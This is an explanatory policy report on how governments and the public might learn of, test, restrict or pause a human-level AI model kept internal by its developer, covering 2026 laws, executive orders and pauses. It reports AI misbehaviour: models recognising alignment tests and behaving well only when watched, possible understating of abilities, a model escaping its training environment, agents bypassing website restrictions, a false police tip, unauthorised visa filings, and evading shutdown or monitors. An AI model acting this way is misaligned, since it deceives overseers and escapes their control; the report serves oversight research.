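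Outside testers need more access to a model than customers get. Under the European Union's code of practice, as described in METR's (2026) guide to AI regulation for company staff, evaluators may need to see a model's written reasoning and internal activity, and to use a version with minimal safeguards. The code also recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 and that other developers joined in May 2026. METR, a private evaluator, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

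Most of this work is due only by release, when the developer's staff may already have used the model for months. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before general internal use, but no outsider is publicly known to have taken part in the decision to allow that use.

METR has come closest to testing internal deployment from outside. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and review unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. The four companies took part voluntarily,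 so a company that had just built human-level AI and wanted to keep it quiet could decline.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a willing company may learn less from alignment tests than it used to. METR's *Notes* summarise research, dated 16 November 2026, in which staff had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about an alignment test looks artificial.

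A model that knows it is taking an alignment test can behave well just for the test. A pass can therefore be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that their tests catch such a model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave drops to about 2%. But if a model that would misbehave recognises the tests four times out of five, and always behaves well when it does, the tests catch it only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 17%.

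METR's finding that recent models can recognise tests gives developers less reason to feel reassured when a model passes one. It isn't evidence that these models are misaligned, since a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway.

Capability tests matter more for detecting human-level AI, and a model's recognising that it is being tested affects them differently. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so a high score is convincing even if the model recognised the test, as long as the answers weren't in its training data. A low score is less convincing because the model might have recognised the test and understated its abilities, though METR's November finding isn't evidence that models do this.

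### What Washington can ask to see

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden order that had required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Loesel writes that the administration then mostly left the industry alone. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed this, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

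The order told officials to develop a classified test of AI hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

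The 30 days count back from a planned release, so they don't limit how long a company can use a model before officials see it. If the company never plans a release, they never begin. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have got access on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. With GPT-4, the government would have got access in February 2023, about six months after OpenAI finished training it.

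The NSA's test also covers only hacking. A human-level model would probably hack well enough to qualify, since skilled people do, but officials couldn't tell from the result whether it could also run a research programme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Many of the best Chinese models are open.

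### Is voluntary access really a licence?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had explained his reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the government had forced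 Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that refused.

Conner works at a liberal think tank, but people on the right reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the order had really created a mandatory system of prior approval.

The main point against them is legal. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that a real licensing requirement would need a statutory basis, which the order doesn't invoke. A company could in theory refuse and win in court, but that would take time, and the administration would have other ways to hurt it. Conner seems right about how the system works in practice, at least for companies that want to sell their models.

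The government delayed public access to GPT-5.6 but not its disclosure. The public heard about the model on 26 June and had to wait at least 12 days to use it. The larger effect may be on whether companies release powerful models at all. If a company needs approval to sell a model but not to use it internally, selling a powerful model becomes more difficult and keeping it internal becomes more attractive.

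The administration has also kept its own rules secret. It said it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the contents, the names of the participating companies or the legal basis. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner wrote that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. De Mooy (2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*) made similar complaints in August about a process led by an intelligence agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials and any company have agreed that officials will examine models the company keeps internal. Such agreements may exist, since VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than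 the public knows.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks write in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary and include independent audits and protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

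The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

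Allowing auditors to examine internal models would be a substantial change. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the published deadlines don't commit anyone to publish the findings. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor didn't see its best model until 2028, or only checked paperwork.

The task force behind these dates has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It took this step, its first official action, because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that a State Department spokesman disclosed the incident in October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so some reports about unreleased models now reach a senior intelligence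 official. But under this instruction, a company would have nothing to report about a model that did its work without incident.

### Laws that require reports

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed binding rules. These apply to developers based on how many arithmetic operations they use to train a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
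|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with a training run above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Developers with a training run above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions, if the model reaches the EU |
| Internal use | Summary of catastrophic risks to the state every three months | Same | General safety framework to the AI Office |
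| Serious incident | State office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State office within 72 hours; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
| Release | Public report no later than release | Same | Detailed report to the AI Office before release |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and release reports | Same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

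Of the three laws, California's SB 53, a transparency act that also protects some whistleblowers, is the only American one already in force. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential quarterly summaries about catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. As METR explains, a catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of control. Companies publish a general safety framework, which must cover internal use, and a report on each new model at release.

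The duty to report an incident within 15 days also depends on harm or danger. It covers, for instance, injuries from loss of control and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. If a model filed a visa application and hurt nobody, the company might not have to report it. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a business that spends tens of billions on data centres.

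Because of the revenue condition, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have to report incidents but wouldn't have to send California quarterly summaries, however capable its models were. It would also publish no release reports, because it would have no product releases. A newcomer that reached human level with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations would fall outside the state laws altogether.

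New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The main differences are the 72-hour deadline and a register, which requires large developers to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

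Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and the code of practice explains how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must find another way to show that it complies. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They should also have outside evaluators assess each new frontier model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one, and assess their most capable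 models at least every six months.

The state laws may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation, but also reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. If Congress overrode the requirement for quarterly summaries without enacting a similar one, no American government would have a legal right to regular information about internal models.

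### Where internal models escape the rules

All these rules are stricter about release than about internal use. In January, before Illinois had acted, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the rules and a bill in Congress that would create a federal evaluation programme. It identified three gaps.

The rules often leave it unclear whether a company's internal use of a model triggers any duty. The California and New York laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so a model that 50 researchers use all day may or may not count.

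European law is harder to interpret. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model which only does AI research is therefore excluded. Kwon and Casper think the Act does cover most internal deployment, because the law can treat a model as if it were on the market once a company builds it into a working system for its own use. They add that the exemption for scientific research shouldn't extend to AI that helps develop commercial products. Their reading is reasonable but untested, and it concerns use inside the EU, so it is harder to apply to a model that only staff in San Francisco can use.

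Another gap is that companies assess models at fixed points while internal models keep changing. Products have versions, and customers complain if they change too often, but an internal model may get new training, tools and permissions every week. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily in February. By March it may be able to do far more, but the company may never have judged any single change large enough to report. METR found that time horizons, the length of tasks models can do, were recently doubling every 89 days, so they may double between one quarterly summary and the next.

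They call their last gap information asymmetry. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and journalists generate information about it. Nothing comparable happens with an internal model, so regulators know only what the company tells them. They often can't demand more, because they would first need to know that the model exists. The bill in Congress, for example, would let officials request a model's code, training data and parameters, but a company that never released the model could ignore its duties for years without anyone noticing. Even California's quarterly reports are summaries, and the state has no independent way to check them against the underlying data. A summary can leave out a lot, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did.

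Illinois's later law narrows the information gap. Auditors will be able to see everything reasonably necessary, and they must have no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But METR calls this a procedural audit, meaning that the auditor checks whether the company wrote a safety framework, followed it and published the required reports, not whether its models are safe or what they can do. A company that had built human-level AI could pass if it had followed its own procedures.

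The law does less about the other two gaps. METR's list of the main ways Illinois goes further than California doesn't include a definition of extensive internal use. An annual audit is also a slow way to track a model that changes every week. Europe's rules became enforceable in August, which gives the AI Office a chance to settle what they cover but doesn't add a duty to report on models that stay internal.

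### Proposals for closing the gaps

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had already proposed a set of measures for internal deployment. They surveyed more than 20 laws and bills and found that most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than a public release, so legislators may not need an entirely new framework. Their recommendations are addressed to companies:

- Test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, before staff start using it.
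- Decide who may use the model internally, and for what.
- Set up a team to supervise internal use and a board to oversee the decisions.
- Write a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, before internal deployment, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.
- Plan with governments for emergencies.

Some of this has started to happen. The Accord's monitoring teams and board committees resemble the proposed team and board, and Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it internally. The proposed system card would most directly affect an undisclosed arrival, but it hasn't been adopted. Anthropic, for example, published its card for Mythos Preview weeks after staff began using the model.

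Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in exchange for such information. A company might accept, since it needs both. But the card would go to officials and not to the public, so an arrival that might otherwise have been fully hidden would be known to the government but still undisclosed to the public.

Kwon and Casper set out further options without endorsing any of them. Regulators could apply duties according to what a model does, for example once a company relies on it for important work. This would be well targeted, but officials would again depend on the company to describe the work. Regulators could instead require a company to report once it uses more than a set amount of computing to run a model. Officials could check that more easily, and a secret automated research department would use a great deal of computing, but so would many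 harmless activities. Companies could also keep logs for inspectors to examine. American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, so inspection and commercial secrecy can coexist. AI regulators would need to hire people who can understand what they inspect.

### If a human-level model stayed inside the company

Suppose a large American developer realises on 1 February 2027 that its newest model can do essentially all the cognitive work of its skilled staff. The company uses the model for AI research and has no plans to release it. It has signed the EU code and the Accord, complies with every law, and volunteers no further information. For simplicity, assume it sends its quarterly summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

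| Who might learn of it | First notice the company owes | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 31 March 2027, after 58 days | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | The same date, if the model falls under New York's law | Much the same |
| EU AI Office | None, unless there is a serious incident or the Act covers the model's internal use | At most a general description of the company's safety procedures |
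| NSA and CAISI | None | Whatever the company chooses to share |
| The company's auditor under the Accord | No fixed date | Depends on the auditor's contract |
| The public | None until a release, or a redacted audit in Illinois in 2028 or later | A check on the company's procedures |

California would probably hear first. If the company had made the discovery on 1 April instead, the wait would have been about three months. The state might still not realise what it had learned, because the law requires the company to report on catastrophic risk but not on whether a model has reached human level. The company would have to consider hacking, weapons and loss of control, and a model this capable should score highly on at least some of them. But the company could truthfully write that its safeguards keep the risk low, and officials would have only that summary to judge by. If they did understand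 its significance, they could pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

The company would not have to report the model to anyone in the federal government. It might tell the White House anyway for the reasons Kokotajlo gives, and a company with a testing agreement might find it awkward to leave the model out. Federal officials could well learn of the model within days, but this would depend on the company deciding to tell them. The example of the encryption weaknesses suggests that officials could then keep quiet for months.

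Regulators would learn of a human-level model sooner if it misbehaved than if it worked as intended. If the model deceived its developers to get round their controls on 1 February, and they discovered it that day, they would have to tell New York by 4 February and California by 16 February. EU regulators might also learn of it within days if the incident caused serious harm and the AI Act applied.

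The public would have a few clues. Under California's law, a company must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, so a new chapter on automated research might attract attention. The company would also keep publishing reports on the models it sells, but these wouldn't have to describe the unreleased one. If it released the human-level model on 1 September, it could legally publish its report on that model the same day, seven months after the discovery.

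An employee could tell people sooner. California protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. From January, Illinois's law may also protect someone who goes to the press, METR thinks, because it bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith and doesn't specify who has to receive the disclosure. But the employee would need a violation to report, such as a misleading summary, and a company's silence about human-level AI would not be one.

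## Withdrawing, pausing and shutting down models

People often respond to worries about a sudden arrival by saying that somebody could switch the AI off once an employee, an auditor or a government official finds out about a dangerous model. Switching it off can mean four different things, and only some of them affect whether human-level AI arrives at all.

| Power | Who holds it | Effect on the arrival of human-level AI |
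|---|---|---|
| Ending a running process | The developer's staff and automatic monitors; customers, for their own sessions | None, since the developer can start the model again |
| Withdrawing a released model | The developer; in practice also the US Commerce Department | None directly, since the developer still has the model |
| Halting a training run | The developer | Delays it, if the run stops early enough |
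| Agreeing not to train past a limit | The leading developers together, or governments through law | Postpones it for as long as everyone keeps to the limit |

Withdrawal also doesn't work for open models, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep running it.

### How Washington took two models offline

The clearest use of any of these powers came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

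According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and also present in other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it wasn't immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

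The letter restricted Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones, so the company could lawfully have kept using the models for its own research. It is unclear whether Anthropic did so, or how much its research slowed during the two weeks when its foreign staff needed a licence. The episode shows that the US government can take a model away from the public within a day, but not that it can stop a company from using one internally.

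Mayer Brown notes that, on a wide reading of the letter, a company could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so an order that broad could seriously slow a training run even if its text didn't refer to training.

The legal basis is uncertain, though. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is generally not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. One department can therefore act very quickly, but only on a model it knows about. This model was already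 on sale, and outsiders had found the problem.

### Promises to pause

Developers can halt their own training at any time, and many have promised to do so under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to define an intolerable level of risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the agreement had no penalties.

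Some companies later loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it narrowed that promise to delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both changes reflect the worry that a company that stops alone will fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

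OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but in response to incidents, not because a test result had crossed a threshold. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety work.

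On 20 September an internal research model got out of its restricted training environment. Within a week, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to have to pause again. TechSpot reports that OpenAI gave up on training the model involved and planned to start a fresh run.

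The pause went further than the June withdrawal in that it temporarily restricted the internal use that could lead to an intelligence explosion, since an AI can't do much research without tools. But OpenAI alone decided what the pause covered and when it would end. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that it had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside verifier. OpenAI's agents were still completing research tasks in October, so either the pause ended within weeks or it didn't cover the models that most staff were using.

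Pauses this short make little difference to when human-level AI arrives. If time horizons double every 89 days, METR's fastest estimate, two weeks without any progress would leave them about 10% shorter than otherwise. A company can also recover some of the lost time, because its researchers can keep planning and running small experiments while the big run is paused.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

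A longer slowdown would probably need rivals to slow down too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

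Pachocki proposed a way to do this in the November essay that made OpenAI's loss figures public. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to exceed them until they understood their models' behaviour well enough. Stanciuc reports that they would also need better monitoring tools, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning (*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). They would agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims.

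Under this plan, the length of a pause would depend on how fast the science of understanding models advanced, and could range from weeks to years. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Pretraining loss has an advantage as the basis for a limit because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan agrees. A company could therefore estimate in advance whether a planned run would cross the limit. But testers can only run a capability test on a model that already exists, and if that model is at human level, human-level AI has already arrived. Loss may also be a better basis than the amount of computing power used, as a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz argues, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

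### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of using loss, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train the model or how they format the test. And if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica adds that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

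Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how serious the first drawback is. The capability scores are on AECI, Anthropic's in-house index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

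Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree less than it seems. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

Research speed-up is the metric most directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, but METR's work at Anthropic showed how hard it is to measure. A company that had to stop training when its speed-up crossed a threshold would also have a strong reason to dispute the figure.

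Loss is easier to measure precisely, but each company tests its models on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable enough to set a common limit. The companies could all test on one shared text instead, provided that nobody trained on it.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose another approach, which is to restrict how much of their computing power companies can use to make AI more capable. Deciding which work counts is difficult because companies could relabel their projects to avoid the restriction. Counting everything would be simplest, but it would also hold back safety research. Westover and Sheffield would therefore exempt some safety work and product development, and count an activity as capabilities work when in doubt.

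They also want the limit to let companies serve outside users, partly because access lets the public learn what models can do. Such a limit could reduce secrecy as well as slow development, since a company would have computing power it could use for customers but not for building a stronger model. It would do little to restrict small experiments, which Westover and Sheffield treat as negligible. That matters if researchers can develop important algorithms on a handful of chips, as Scher suggests they often do.

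### Why there is no common limit yet

By early December 2026 the companies had not agreed on any common limit. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's September call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Legislation could remove that risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without human oversight. Amodei still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

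The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. One can share Karpf's worry without doubting Amodei's sincerity. If each company measures its own models and enforces its own limit, the system is most likely to fail when a company is close to something extremely valuable, such as human-level AI.

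### Noticing in time

Nobody can use these powers until someone notices a reason to, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long that takes.

| Incident | What is known about the response |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI model gets out of its training environment, 20 September | A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes; staff stopped the run more than two and a half hours later |
| A Claude model sends a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it |
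| An OpenAI agent bypasses restrictions on an Australian health statistics site, June | The authorities heard about it in September |

OpenAI's response in September was by far the fastest. A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand. A delay of two and a half hours matters little if a model is answering a research question, but it could matter a lot if the model is copying itself or attacking another system. Any delay would be more dangerous if the model tried to avoid being shut down.

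The other two delays were hundreds of times longer. The public timeline of the Australian case doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to notice from any time it then took to tell the authorities. The September incident was probably noticed sooner because a model leaving a sealed environment crosses a boundary that a monitor can watch, while a form sent to a public website looks like ordinary internet traffic. Typical delays may be longer than these, since the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed.

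Models also keep improving during such delays. At METR's fastest doubling time, OpenAI could have had a model capable of tasks twice as long by the time the Australian authorities heard about the June breach.

Human-level AI would be harder to notice than any of these incidents, because reaching it doesn't involve breaking a rule or crossing a boundary. Staff would see a model doing better on many kinds of work and might argue for weeks about what the improvement meant, especially if their tests had become too easy to measure it.

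A jump to human-level AI in a single training run would leave the least time to respond, because the developer might discover it only when testing the finished model. It would then be too late to halt training, and the company could only decline to use the model or delete it.

If a company built human-level AI without announcing it, its staff would know what they had but might not want to stop. Officials whom the company had told could send another export letter, but the model would have no public users to cut off, and American employees could keep working with it. If the company kept the model fully hidden, nobody outside could use any of the four powers.

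The evaluators whom Amodei and Kaplan want to place inside companies could shorten these delays. Amodei proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could learn about a new model while it was still in training, months before most outsiders do now. To stop a training run, they would also need the authority to do so or permission to warn someone who has it, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much a company may want to keep confidential.
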